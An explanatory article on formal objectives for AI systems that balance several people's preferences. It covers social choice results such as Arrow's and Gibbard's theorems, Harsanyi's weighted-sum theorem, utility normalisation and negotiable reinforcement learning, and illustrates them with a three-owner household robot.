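# Formal definitions of AI systems that balance the preferences of several people

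## What has to be specified before an AI can serve several people

An AI system that acts for more than one person needs an objective that settles what it does when those people want different things. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) observed that most research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, had studied the easier case of one human and one machine, which can share a goal. With several humans, no system can match everybody's preferences perfectly, and the problem involves social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. Researchers have since proposed various formal objectives for such systems. Some add up numbers representing each person's satisfaction, others imitate bargaining or voting, and a few do not combine present preferences at all.

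A household robot with three owners has three principals, the humans on whose behalf it acts. Ana wants the floors scrubbed by machine, Ben wants the hedge cut, and Chloe, who works nights, wants to sleep until the evening. If Chloe lived alone, the robot's task would be to find out what she wants and do it. With three owners, the robot could know exactly what each of them wants and still have no instruction about whether to start the hedge trimmer while Chloe is asleep.

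Baum (2020) listed three sets of decisions involved in designing an AI to follow a group's views: standing (whose views count), measurement (how the system identifies those views) and aggregation (how it combines them into one). Baum argued that society has no single aggregate view for a machine to discover, so the designer's decisions help determine what the "view of society" turns out to be. A formal definition must also specify which policies the system can choose from and why people would report their preferences honestly.

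Standing, meaning whose preferences count, is hard to settle even for a system that serves one household, since running a hedge trimmer also affects the neighbours. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) starts from everyone whom a system will affect, and adds that small children and animals would need somebody to represent them. A developer who cannot ask all of these people could draw a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let people elect or appoint delegates. In practice, developers have mostly used crowdwork platforms and contracting firms to recruit annotators, the people who compare AI outputs to supply training data, and these annotators may not be among the principals. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that if the contractors do not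 resemble the wider public, the trained system optimises an implicit aggregation rule rather than society's preferences.

People can express their preferences by comparing two outputs, ranking several, rating them on a scale, approving or rejecting them, or writing a comment. Conitzer and colleagues want a format that feels natural to people, is informative about their values, and can be used in training. Many formats fail one of these criteria. For instance, sorting answers alphabetically is easy and machine-readable but conveys nothing about what people want.

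The set of feasible policies matters as much as the rule for choosing among them. A robot that can alternate between owners or toss a coin has options that a robot with one fixed routine lacks. For a language model, the options might be single answers or probability distributions over answers. Sometimes the best choice is to build several systems, much as a group that cannot agree on a restaurant can split up. But separate systems don't remove the conflict when what one system does affects other people, as when Chloe hears the hedge trimmer whichever robot is using it.

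### Utilities, policies and lotteries

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the numbers describe how a person would choose under uncertainty. Call any assignment of probabilities to outcomes, adding up to one, a lottery. The expected utility of a lottery $p$ is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

$$U(p) = \sum_x p(x)\,U(x).$$

A person with utility function $U$ prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. A policy is a rule, possibly randomized, for what the AI does in each situation it might meet. The household example has only one situation, an ordinary weekday, and the robot can follow one of four routines. The owners' utilities, on a scale from 0 to 10, are as follows.

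| Routine | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: loud work all day | 7 | 7 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Q: no loud work | 3 | 4 | 10 | 17 | 120 | 3 |
| R: loud garden work, late afternoon only | 4 | 6 | 6 | 16 | 144 | 4 |
| S: loud and quiet hours in turn | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 125 | 5 |

The last three columns show social welfare functions, formulas that combine everyone's utilities into one score. Fickinger and colleagues give two examples, the sum, which they call utilitarian, and the minimum, which they call egalitarian. If the robot has to pick one routine without randomising, Q has the highest sum (17), R the highest product (144) and S the highest minimum (5). P wins a majority vote because Ana and Ben both rank it first. Each of the four routines therefore wins under some familiar rule, even though nobody in the house is confused or dishonest.

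Pareto optimality is a weaker standard that does not require choosing among these formulas. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other feasible policy makes one principal better off without making another worse off. If the robot must settle on a single routine, all four are Pareto optimal, so the standard does not narrow the choice. If the robot may randomise, S is no longer Pareto optimal, even though the owners' preferences are the same. Tossing a fair coin each morning between P and Q gives Ana an expected utility of 5, Ben 5.5 and Chloe 5, which is better than S for Ben and no worse for the other two.

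The table also contains more information than most procedures can use. Ana's ranking is P, S, R, Q and Chloe's is Q, R, S, P. These rankings show that they disagree about P and Q, but not that the choice moves Ana by 4 points and Chloe by 10. Those differences are intensities of preference, and their size depends on the scale used for each person. If all of Chloe's numbers were halved, Chloe would still make the same choices, including choices among lotteries, so the new numbers would describe Chloe's preferences equally well. But the sums would become 14 for P, 12 for Q, 13 for R and 12.5 for S, and P would now have the highest sum. Adding utilities therefore requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that a gain to one person is larger or smaller than a gain to another. The product needs no such judgement about Chloe's scale, because halving Chloe's numbers halves every product and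 R still has the highest, but it does depend on where each person's zero is.

### How developers train on comparisons

Developers usually train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which infers people's preferences from their judgements instead of starting with known utilities. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard form. A pretrained model produces two or more answers to a prompt, and annotators pick the one they prefer. The developer pools these judgements and uses them to fit a reward model, a learned function that scores any answer and replaces human judgement in the rest of the training. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model's policy to raise the average score, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. This procedure treats annotators as interchangeable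 and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. When their preferences really do differ, the reward model combines them, whether or not anyone chose the rule for doing so. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likewise argues that every objective for learning from preferences implicitly defines a collective decision rule.

The step from comparisons to scores usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ depends only on the difference in their rewards:

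$$\Pr(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}.$$

Two options with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of one point gives the option with the higher reward a chance of about 73%, and a gap of three points about 95%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded comparisons as likely as possible. Suppose the only data were one comparison between P and Q from each owner. Two of the three owners prefer P, so the fitted reward of P is higher than that of Q by ln 2, or about 0.69. The gap would be the same whether Chloe mildly disliked P or could not live with it.

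### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

One might give up on intensities and let the owners vote on each pair of options. That worked in the table, where P is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. It need not work on the next question. Suppose the owners must decide which job the robot does first, and rank the jobs like this:

- Ana: kitchen, garden, laundry
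- Ben: garden, laundry, kitchen
- Chloe: laundry, kitchen, garden

Ana and Chloe prefer the kitchen to the garden, Ana and Ben prefer the garden to the laundry, and Ben and Chloe prefer the laundry to the kitchen. The majority preference is circular, so whichever job the robot starts with, two of its three owners would have preferred the same other job. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. A reward model that gives each job a single score cannot reproduce the circle, because numerical scores always put the jobs in an order. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives this limitation as a reason why several researchers have looked for alternatives to the Bradley–Terry model.

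Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether some other procedure would do better. Arrow considered procedures that take each person's ranking of a fixed set of options, ties allowed, and return a collective preference. (Arrow called these procedures social welfare functions, though they take rankings as input and not utilities.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions:

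- Unrestricted domain: the procedure works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking of the options, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto, or unanimity: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences the collective ranking follows in every case, whatever the others prefer.
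- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of any two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

Arrow proved that for a finite group and more than two options, no procedure satisfies all five.

Independence is the condition that people dispute most, and the Borda count violates it. With four options, each voter's first choice gets four points, the second three, and so on. Suppose one voter ranks them W, X, Y, Z and two others rank them X, W, Y, Z. Then X has 11 points and W has 10. If the first voter moves X from second place to last, X falls to 9 and W wins. No voter has changed their ranking of W relative to X, but the collective ranking of the pair has reversed. Critics of the condition reply that Y and Z were not irrelevant, since they were on the ballot and a voter's view of them may indicate how much that voter minds X.

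Dropping the independence condition still does not determine which procedure to use. Conitzer and colleagues construct an election with 23 voters and three candidates in which three procedures choose different winners from the same ballots: the Borda count, instant runoff (which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes) and ranked pairs (which discards the narrowest majorities in a cycle).

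It is less clear how far these results constrain an AI developer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* calls Arrow-style results suggestive for RLHF but not directly decisive. RLHF differs from an election because a language model's possible answers are practically unlimited, annotators compare only a tiny sample of them, and the reward model has to generalise to the rest. But preferences still conflict, and a designer who wants a collective ranking from individual rankings will have to specify which of the five conditions the system need not satisfy.

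### Honest reports and Gibbard's theorems

So far the owners have told the truth. Suppose the robot asks each of them to rate the routines from 0 to 10 and follows the one with the highest total. Honest ratings lead to Q, which Ana values at 3. If Ana instead reports 10 for P and 0 for Q, then P, which Ana values at 7, wins with 17 points against 16 for R, 15 for S and 14 for Q. Chloe, expecting this, could avoid P by rating R at 10, which raises R's total to 20. The ratings are then poor evidence of what the owners want.

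A procedure is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Such procedures exist in special settings. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, an evaluator thinks an answer deserves a 3 and expects two others to give it a 6. If the system takes the average, reporting 0 instead of 3 lowers the result from 5 to 4, which is closer to what the evaluator wanted. If it takes the median, the result is 6 either way. The median is strategyproof here assuming that each evaluator only wants the final rating to be as close as possible to their honest rating.

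Without assumptions of that sort, far fewer schemes are possible. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about schemes that select a single option from people's rankings without using chance. If such a scheme has three or more possible outcomes, then either someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking, or the scheme is dictatorial, meaning that one person always gets their favourite among the possible outcomes. The theorem holds whether or not ballots may contain ties. Gibbard derived it from a broader result about game forms, which specify a game's rules and outcomes but not the players' utilities. Only a trivial game form can guarantee every player, whatever their utilities, a dominant strategy, which is one that is best whatever the others do.

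Choosing the outcome partly by chance helps a little against manipulation. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) considered schemes in which a finite set of voters rank a finite set of options without ties, and the ballots determine a lottery over the options. A voter manipulates such a scheme if misreporting their ranking gets them a lottery with higher expected utility. Gibbard proved that any strategyproof scheme, meaning one that no voter can ever manipulate, is a probability mixture of unilateral schemes, in which only one voter's ballot has any effect, and duple schemes, in which only two fixed options can ever win. For example, adopting the first choice on a randomly drawn ballot is a mixture of unilateral schemes, and holding a majority vote between two randomly drawn options is a mixture of duple schemes. Gibbard called both unattractive.

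A corollary is that, when there are at least three options, a strategyproof scheme that never selects an option everyone ranks below some other must be a random dictatorship, which picks a person by fixed probabilities and adopts that person's favourite. If each person in the household is equally likely to be picked, the scheme selects P with probability 2/3 and Q with probability 1/3, giving expected utilities of about 5.7 for Ana, 6 for Ben and 3.3 for Chloe.

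The other corollary is that a strategyproof scheme must be an outright dictatorship if it always produces a lottery that is Pareto optimal before the draw, meaning that no other lottery would be better for everyone. A random dictatorship can fail this condition when two people have a good compromise available. Suppose one person values three options at 10, 9 and 0, and the other values them at 0, 9 and 10. Drawing a ballot at random gives each person an expected utility of 5, while the middle option would give both of them 9.

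The 1977 theorem needs a small qualification when ballots can express indifference. A scheme can then choose one voter's favourite and, if that voter has several tied favourites, let a second voter choose among them. This scheme is strategyproof but isn't a mixture of the two kinds. Gibbard considered the exception minor, because every strategyproof scheme must still behave like such a mixture on ballots without ties.

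*Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) shows that asking people for more than a ranking offers little help. In this result, the players' strategies can be anything, including numerical ratings, provided that players, strategies and options are finite in number. Suppose a game form gives every player a dominant strategy whatever their utilities. Then, on a set of strategies that includes a dominant one for each possible utility scale, it is again a probability mixture of unilateral and duple game forms. The result is general enough that Fickinger and colleagues could apply it to a robot that learns from watching people work.

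### What the different designs give up

Arrow's conditions are a convenient way to sort the proposals, because each family of designs drops or alters a different one.

Several designs drop the premise that rankings are the only input: weighted sums of utility, their extension to people with different beliefs, assistance games in which a robot learns several people's goals, and designs that estimate each person's utility separately. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that measuring the intensity of preferences does not remove the impossibility unless utilities are also comparable between people, which is the judgement that Chloe's rescaled numbers called for. A 1955 theorem by John Harsanyi, which derives the weighted sum from conditions on rational choice under risk, can be used to justify these designs. Bargaining solutions use intensities without comparing utilities between people. They measure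 each person's gain from a disagreement point, the outcome each party receives if no bargain is reached, so the ranking of two options depends on a third, which violates independence.

Independence also fails when developers fit one reward model to pooled comparisons, because under ideal conditions this orders answers by their Borda scores. Requiring the reward model to respect unanimous and majority preferences does not restore independence. No procedure can satisfy both unanimity and independence if it must return a ranking for every combination of individual rankings and has no dictator.

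Other designs don't require a collective ranking. A maximal lottery picks an option at random, with probabilities set so that no other lottery beats it in expected majority margin. When majority preferences form a cycle, as with kitchen, garden and laundry, it gives the options probabilities instead of ranking them. Keeping several reward functions can also avoid the ranking if each group gets its own system, but comparisons between people are needed again once one policy has to serve all the groups.

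The remaining way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to restrict which preferences people can have. If the options lie along a line, and everyone likes them less the further they are from a personal favourite, majority voting among an odd number of people never produces a cycle, and the median person's favourite wins. Proposals to follow people's idealised values rely on a similar but looser hope that reflection would leave fewer conflicts to resolve. Proposals based on people's power or on agreed norms use something other than preference rankings, so Arrow's theorem does not apply to them as it stands.

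Gibbard's theorems apply across this classification, and most of the designs remain open to manipulation. The exceptions change the game people play or restrict the preferences they are assumed to have. Fickinger and colleagues let people's demonstrations have consequences for the demonstrators themselves, so that anyone who gives a misleading one loses something by it. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features of the outcome. They show that random dictatorship is then strategyproof, and so is deciding each question the system will face by a separate vote.

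## Maximising a weighted sum of everyone's utility

The simplest objective for a system with several principals multiplies each person's expected utility by a weight and adds up the results. If $w_i$ is the weight of person $i$, and $U_i(\pi)$ is the expected utility that policy $\pi$ gives them, the system picks the policy with the highest

$$W(\pi) = \sum_i w_i\,U_i(\pi).$$

In the household, weights of 0.1 for Ana, 0.6 for Ben and 0.3 for Chloe give R a score of 5.8, ahead of Q on 5.7, S on 5 and P on 4.9, so the robot does its garden work in the late afternoon. Equal weights select Q, and weights that favour Ana strongly enough select P. No set of positive weights selects S, because the coin toss between P and Q is better than S for Ben and no worse for the others, and so always scores higher than S. The coin toss's score is the average of the scores of P and Q, so at least one of them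 must also score higher than S.

The usual argument for this objective is a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. AI researchers still rely on it. Wojtowicz and colleagues, for example, cite it as their reason for considering only weighted sums when they combine people's preferences about a model's behaviour.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem concerns lotteries over outcomes, and a ranking of those lotteries on behalf of the group. For an AI system, the group's ranking is the one the system acts on. The theorem makes four assumptions:

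- Individual rationality: each person's preferences among lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list four. Completeness means that the person can compare any two lotteries, and transitivity that the comparisons never run in a circle. Independence means that adding the same chance of a third lottery to two others leaves their order unchanged. Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of them settles the matter.
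- Group rationality: the group's ranking satisfies the same axioms.
- Shared beliefs: everyone attaches the same probabilities to the consequences of each policy. The theorem fails when people's beliefs differ.
- Pareto: if every person finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group, and if somebody also strictly prefers it, so does the group.

Suppose that $U_i$ is a utility function whose expected value represents person $i$'s preferences, and $U$ is one that does the same for the group. The theorem, as Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, state it, is that there are positive weights $w_i$ and a constant $b$ such that

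$$U = \sum_i w_i\,U_i + b.$$

Harsanyi's original Pareto condition was weaker. It required only that the group be indifferent between two options whenever everyone in it is, which allows some weights to be zero or negative.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof that needs little mathematics. Take just Ana and Ben. Set each person's scale so that their worst outcome has utility 0 and their best has utility 1, and set the group's scale so that it is 0 when both get their worst and 1 when both get their best. Write $G(a,s)$ for the group's utility when Ana gets something worth $a$ to her and Ben gets something worth $s$ to him. Now compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives both people these things and tails gives both their worst outcome. In the other, heads gives Ana hers while Ben gets his worst, and tails does the reverse. Ana faces a 50% chance of $a$ and a 50% chance of 0 in both cases,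 so she is indifferent. So is Ben, for the same reason, and by the Pareto condition the group must be indifferent too. Since the group follows expected utility,

$$\tfrac12 G(a,s) + \tfrac12\cdot 0 = \tfrac12 G(a,0) + \tfrac12 G(0,s).$$

It remains to work out the two terms on the right. Ana is indifferent between getting $a$ for certain and getting her best outcome with probability $a$ and her worst otherwise. If Ben gets his worst outcome either way, the Pareto condition makes the group indifferent as well, so $G(a,0) = a\,G(1,0)$. The same reasoning gives $G(0,s) = s\,G(0,1)$. Calling the two constants $w_A$ and $w_B$,

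$$G(a,s) = w_A\,a + w_B\,s.$$

This proof assumes that any outcome for Ana can be combined with any outcome for Ben. Harsanyi's own proof relied on the same assumption without stating it. The household's four actual routines don't satisfy it, since Chloe can't get a day's sleep while Ana gets her floors scrubbed by machine. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk reply that an ethical theory may consider merely possible situations, and note that other proofs avoid the assumption by using linear algebra. Without the assumption, the weights may no longer be unique. If Ana and Ben had identical utilities, for instance, only the total of their two weights would matter.

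A second argument for weighted sums doesn't require the group to have a ranking. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two parties who share a machine that can choose a policy at random at the start and then follow it. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are the two parties' expected utilities. Randomising adds all the points on the straight lines between policies, which makes the set of available points convex. Every point on the upper edge is then the best one for some pair of weights. Critch concluded that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximises a weighted sum for some weights that are not negative and not both zero. His definition of Pareto optimality excludes only policies that some other policy beats for both parties, so when one weight is zero, a policy can count as Pareto optimal even if another is better for one party and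 equally good for the other. For example, a robot that gave Chloe no weight would have no reason to choose, among policies equally good for Ana and Ben, the one that lets her sleep.

### Where the weights come from

In the proof, $w_A$ is the group's utility when Ana gets her best outcome and Ben his worst. Ana's and Ben's preferences do not determine this number. The theorem shows only that some weights exist if the group's ranking meets the conditions, so the designer must find them.

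Harsanyi thought that impartiality would make the weights equal. In 1953, he imagined an observer who has an equal chance of being any member of society, with that member's tastes as well as circumstances. If the observer follows expected utility theory, they value a policy at the average of everyone's utilities. A blog post, *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, points out that Harsanyi thought this result required no further ethical assumption. But the observer has to compare being Ana under routine P with being Chloe under routine P, and Ana's and Chloe's separate preferences don't include that comparison.

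Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive equal weights from a principle that explicitly compares how well off people are. They assume that it makes sense to say that Ana and Ben are equally well off, and that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who is at which level. Swapping Ana's level and Ben's therefore never changes the group's utility. So once each person's weight is built into the scale of their utility function, the two functions can differ only by a constant, which doesn't affect any choice.

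Without some comparison of this kind, "equal weights" has no definite meaning. Like halving Chloe's numbers, multiplying Ben's by 4 changes no one's choices, but it moves the highest total from Q to P. The totals are now 35 for P, 34 for R, 30 for S and 29 for Q. Dividing Ben's weight by 4 would make Q win again. A person's weight and the unit of their scale affect the outcome only through their product, so fixing one without the other doesn't determine how much the person counts.

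Philosophers disagree about whether the theorem assumes interpersonal comparisons or produces them. John Broome argued that it assumes them, while Richard Jeffrey argued that we could derive them from a fair social ranking together with people's own preferences. Harsanyi held that a rational and impartial person must act as if making such comparisons, much as a rational gambler must act as if assigning probabilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk side with Harsanyi. Either way, an AI system that maximises a weighted sum will treat one person's gain as worth some definite amount of another's loss.

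### Putting people on a common scale

One response is to rescale everyone's utilities by a fixed rule and then add them with equal weights. Range normalisation, also called the zero-one rule, sets each person's worst option to 0 and best to 1. Variance normalisation divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, so that everyone's utilities have the same variance. The table shows both methods applied to the household, counting each routine once. The last two columns add a fifth routine, T, in which the robot sets off the smoke alarm all day. T is worth 0 to everyone.

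| Routine | Sum as reported | Range | Variance | Range, with T available | Variance, with T available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 14 | 2.00 | 1.39 | 2.00 | 1.36 |
| Q | 17 | 1.00 | −1.19 | 2.00 | 1.01 |
| R | 16 | 1.52 | 0.15 | 2.03 | 1.22 |
| S | 15 | 1.33 | −0.35 | 1.93 | 0.98 |

With four routines, both methods choose P, and Q falls from first place to last. Chloe's utilities run from 0 to 10, and shrinking them to the same spread as the others' lets Ana and Ben together outweigh her. Adding T makes R the narrow winner under range normalisation, even though nobody prefers T to R. This happens because T lowers the bottom of Ana's and Ben's scales, so each point of their utility counts for less. Variance normalisation still chooses P, but by a smaller margin.

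The most detailed comparison of these methods comes from work on moral uncertainty, which asks how to act when you are unsure which moral theory is right. Theories, like people, may assign values in units that nobody knows how to compare. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord judge the methods by a principle of "equal say", which means that theories in which you have equal confidence should have equal influence on what you do. They argue against range normalisation with the example of a person who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. The utilitarian theory's values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, while the other theory classes nearly every option as either permitted or forbidden. Range normalisation makes one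 lie as bad as ten billion lives of agony, so the person may not lie to a murderer at the door, even to save their family. Variance normalisation gives the all-or-nothing theory less influence, because options clustered at the two ends of a scale have a high variance. It would likewise give less influence to a person who finds every outcome either wonderful or intolerable.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also formalised equal say in two ways. Variance normalisation followed from plausible axioms under both, but range normalisation followed under only one, so they tentatively prefer variance normalisation.

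They also argue against normalising separately for each decision, which is what the table does. Any such method can recommend A over B, B over C and C over A in successive choices, and it cannot account for a decision mattering more to one party than to another. They propose normalising once across all the decisions that might arise, weighted by how likely each is. This would let Chloe's sleep count for more than the choice of a radio station, but the designer would need a probability distribution over every set of options the robot might face.

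*Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, by the AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong, proposes a way to interpret the normalisation methods. In range normalisation, the unit is the amount of utility you would give up to take control of decisions away from a nemesis trying to minimise your utility. Armstrong long preferred mean-max normalisation, which uses the gap between your best policy and a random one, so that each utility function has the same chance to move the outcome away from random behaviour. In *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, he still found that idea appealing but worried that nobody had properly defined the "random policy". Variance normalisation has a related weakness. Listing Q five times on the robot's menu, with trivial differences, changes the variance of everyone's utilities but not the range.

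How much this matters depends on the purpose of normalisation. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three purposes: finding out how utilities actually compare, treating people fairly even where their utilities differ in strength, and reaching an equitable agreement when there is no fact about how utilities compare. If Chloe would suffer far more than the others from a day of noise, the table's result for P is a mistake if the purpose is accurate comparison, but a deliberate choice if the purpose is fair treatment. Some bargaining rules need a disagreement point instead of a choice of scale.

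Rescaling for the second purpose is the usual answer to the worry about a "utility monster", a person whose preferences are so strong that maximising the sum gives them nearly everything. It limits such a person's influence, but it also limits the influence of someone with a real and urgent need. Guaranteeing each person a minimum level of welfare is another way to protect everyone else. Harsanyi's 1955 paper gives a different reply, based on evidence. If two people show no observable difference in how they react to things, it is unwarranted to suppose that one of them gets much more satisfaction than the other. This is a good reason to distrust someone who merely claims to have unusually strong preferences, but it doesn't help when the person's reactions show that they do.

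### Whether the theorem supports utilitarianism

Harsanyi presented the theorem as an argument for utilitarianism, the view that one outcome is better than another if it contains more total well-being. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the theorem does not establish this view. Its utilities are numbers that predict a person's choices among lotteries, and the proof does not show that they measure how well the person's life goes. Sen complained that the theorem includes no independent concept of individual utility that could be summed to give social welfare. Weymark added that even the sum is partly a matter of convention, since other numbers could represent the same preferences, and with some of them the group's formula would no longer be a weighted sum.

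In an example from Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being. If two people both have a well-being of 5, their total utility is about 4.5. If one has 10 and the other has 0, it is about 3.2. Maximising total utility therefore favours the equal outcome, although total well-being is 10 in both. This is prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, and it satisfies all the conditions of Harsanyi's theorem.

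Harsanyi replied that Sen would have us choose policies by adding up utilities while refusing to call them welfare, which he described as a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, thinks this does not answer Sen, but defends Harsanyi on other grounds. Before decision theory, she argues, words like "well-being" did not refer to one precise quantity. People could say which of two lives was better, but "twice as much better" had no settled meaning. Choices among lotteries supply one. In her view, Harsanyi was therefore making a vague doctrine precise, and could not have confused the original quantity with another because there was none. Greaves accepts that, even then, the theorem yields only a weighted form of utilitarianism.

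Fleurbaey and Mongin answer Sen by adding the independent concept of well-being that he found missing. They start with an observer who, like the classical utilitarians, ranks outcomes that involve no risk by the sum of people's well-being. They then assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries while satisfying the expected-utility axioms and the Pareto condition. Given some technical conditions, including enough variety in people's preferences, both the sum of well-being and a weighted sum of lottery utilities represent the observer's ranking. The two sums can agree across the whole range of outcomes only if each person's well-being is itself a utility function of the kind the theorem uses, up to a change of unit and zero. Anyone else who meets Harsanyi's conditions must therefore maximise a weighted sum of well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin show that a utilitarian who accepts Harsanyi's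 conditions cannot treat the theorem as irrelevant, but they don't claim to have justified utilitarianism itself, and a prioritarian would reject their starting point.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk trace the disagreement to attitudes to risk. The step from utility to well-being is valid if, for each person, a gamble is exactly as good as its average well-being. They admit this looks implausible, since it would make a double-or-nothing bet on all your well-being no worse than declining the bet. Whatever the right attitude to risk is, the theorem links it to the right attitude to inequality. A group that obeys the conditions can be averse to unequal well-being only if individuals should be averse to risking their own.

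The dispute matters to people who build AI systems because the theorem applies only to numbers that come from people's choices among lotteries. If Chloe's 10 for Q is instead a rating of how strongly she feels, or comes from a reward model fitted to pairwise comparisons, adding it to Ana's 3 requires a separate justification.

### Fair lotteries

Peter Diamond, another economist, attacked the assumption of group rationality in 1967. Suppose a benefit can go to only one of two people, and giving it to either would be equally good. Diamond held that tossing a coin is better than handing it to the first person, because the coin gives the second a fair chance. The independence axiom rules this out, since it implies that a random choice between two equally good options is only as good as either one.

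The household has the same problem. If Ana, Ben and Chloe have weights in the ratio 7 to 4 to 4, P and Q tie on 77, while R scores 76 and S scores 75. A coin toss between P and Q also scores 77. A robot that maximises the weighted sum therefore has no reason to toss the coin rather than follow P every day, even though P leaves Chloe with 0 and the coin toss gives her an expected 5.

Harsanyi replied in a 1975 paper, asking in its title whether welfare economists have "a special exemption from Bayesian rationality". He thought they did not, and that someone who acts for other people should, if anything, meet higher standards of rationality than in private life. This restates the axiom more than it answers the example. Broome later gave a stronger defence. If being passed over without a chance is itself a harm, the description of the outcome should include it. Chloe losing a fair toss and Chloe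 being ignored are then different outcomes, and preferring the toss no longer violates independence. But the robot must then learn how much its owners mind unfair procedures as well as noise. Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal instead gave up independence for the group in 1992. Their social welfare function is quadratic in people's expected utilities, and it can rank the coin toss strictly above both of its results.

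### Russell on many principals and malicious preferences

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, uses Harsanyi's theorem in *Human Compatible* (2019), which argues that machines should pursue human preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are. With many people, Russell takes Harsanyi's sum with equal weights as the natural starting point. He worries that a machine that served only its owner would look for ways to benefit the owner at other people's expense wherever the law failed to stop it. But few customers would buy a machine that counted everyone equally, because it might leave its owner without dinner to help hungrier people abroad.

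A sum of preferences also includes preferences about other people. Russell writes a person's utility as their own well-being plus a "caring" coefficient times another person's well-being. The coefficient is positive for a friend and negative for a sadist. Suppose the household table records well-being, and Ben enjoys Chloe's misery, so his coefficient for her is −0.5. His utilities become 7 for P, −1 for Q, 3 for R and 2.5 for S. The totals become 14 for P, 13 for R, 12.5 for S and 12 for Q, so the winner changes from Q to P. Ben's malice has the same effect on the totals as halving Chloe's weight.

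Harsanyi wanted to exclude such preferences, arguing that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt another. Russell is inclined to agree about sadism, and suggests that designers may cautiously bias the system against it. If Ben's coefficient is set to zero, Q maximises the sum again.

Envy is more difficult. If Ben minds being worse off than Chloe, and loses $e$ points of utility for each point by which her well-being exceeds his, then his utility is

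$$w_B - e\,(w_C - w_B) = (1+e)\,w_B - e\,w_C,$$

where $w_B$ and $w_C$ are now the two people's well-being. Chloe's well-being again has a negative coefficient, so a rule that removes negative coefficients would remove envy too. Pride in being better off than others works the same way. Russell points out that these feelings are far more common than sadism, and a good deal of what people want, such as status, consists in having more than somebody else. A machine that ignored all of it would be disregarding a large part of its principals' actual preferences.

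Editing preferences also changes what the theorem guarantees, because the Pareto condition then applies to the edited preferences. In an extreme case, two people might each value the other's suffering twice as much as their own comfort. Both would prefer a policy that hurts them equally, but the system would not carry it out.

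## Serving people who hold different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that people share the same beliefs, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites work by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell for this condition. People who share an AI system often hold different beliefs. Ana may think that the hedge trimmer is too quiet to wake Chloe, while Ben thinks it is loud enough to wake her. In the 2017 paper that the previous section used for its geometric argument, Critch asked what a Pareto optimal policy looks like in such cases, and called his approach negotiable reinforcement learning. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) and *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) developed it further.

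They wanted to make shared systems attractive enough that companies or countries would build one together instead of racing to build their own. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper*, which announced Critch's result, notes that AI developers hold a wide range of beliefs about how hard alignment is. A joint project would have to appeal to all of them.

### Two models of one world

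Critch describes each principal's outlook as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard model of sequential decisions under uncertainty. A POMDP lists the states the world might be in, the actions the AI can take and the observations it might receive. It also gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and the AI's action, and the probability of each observation in each state. The AI never sees the states directly. A utility function scores the whole sequence of states over a fixed number of steps.

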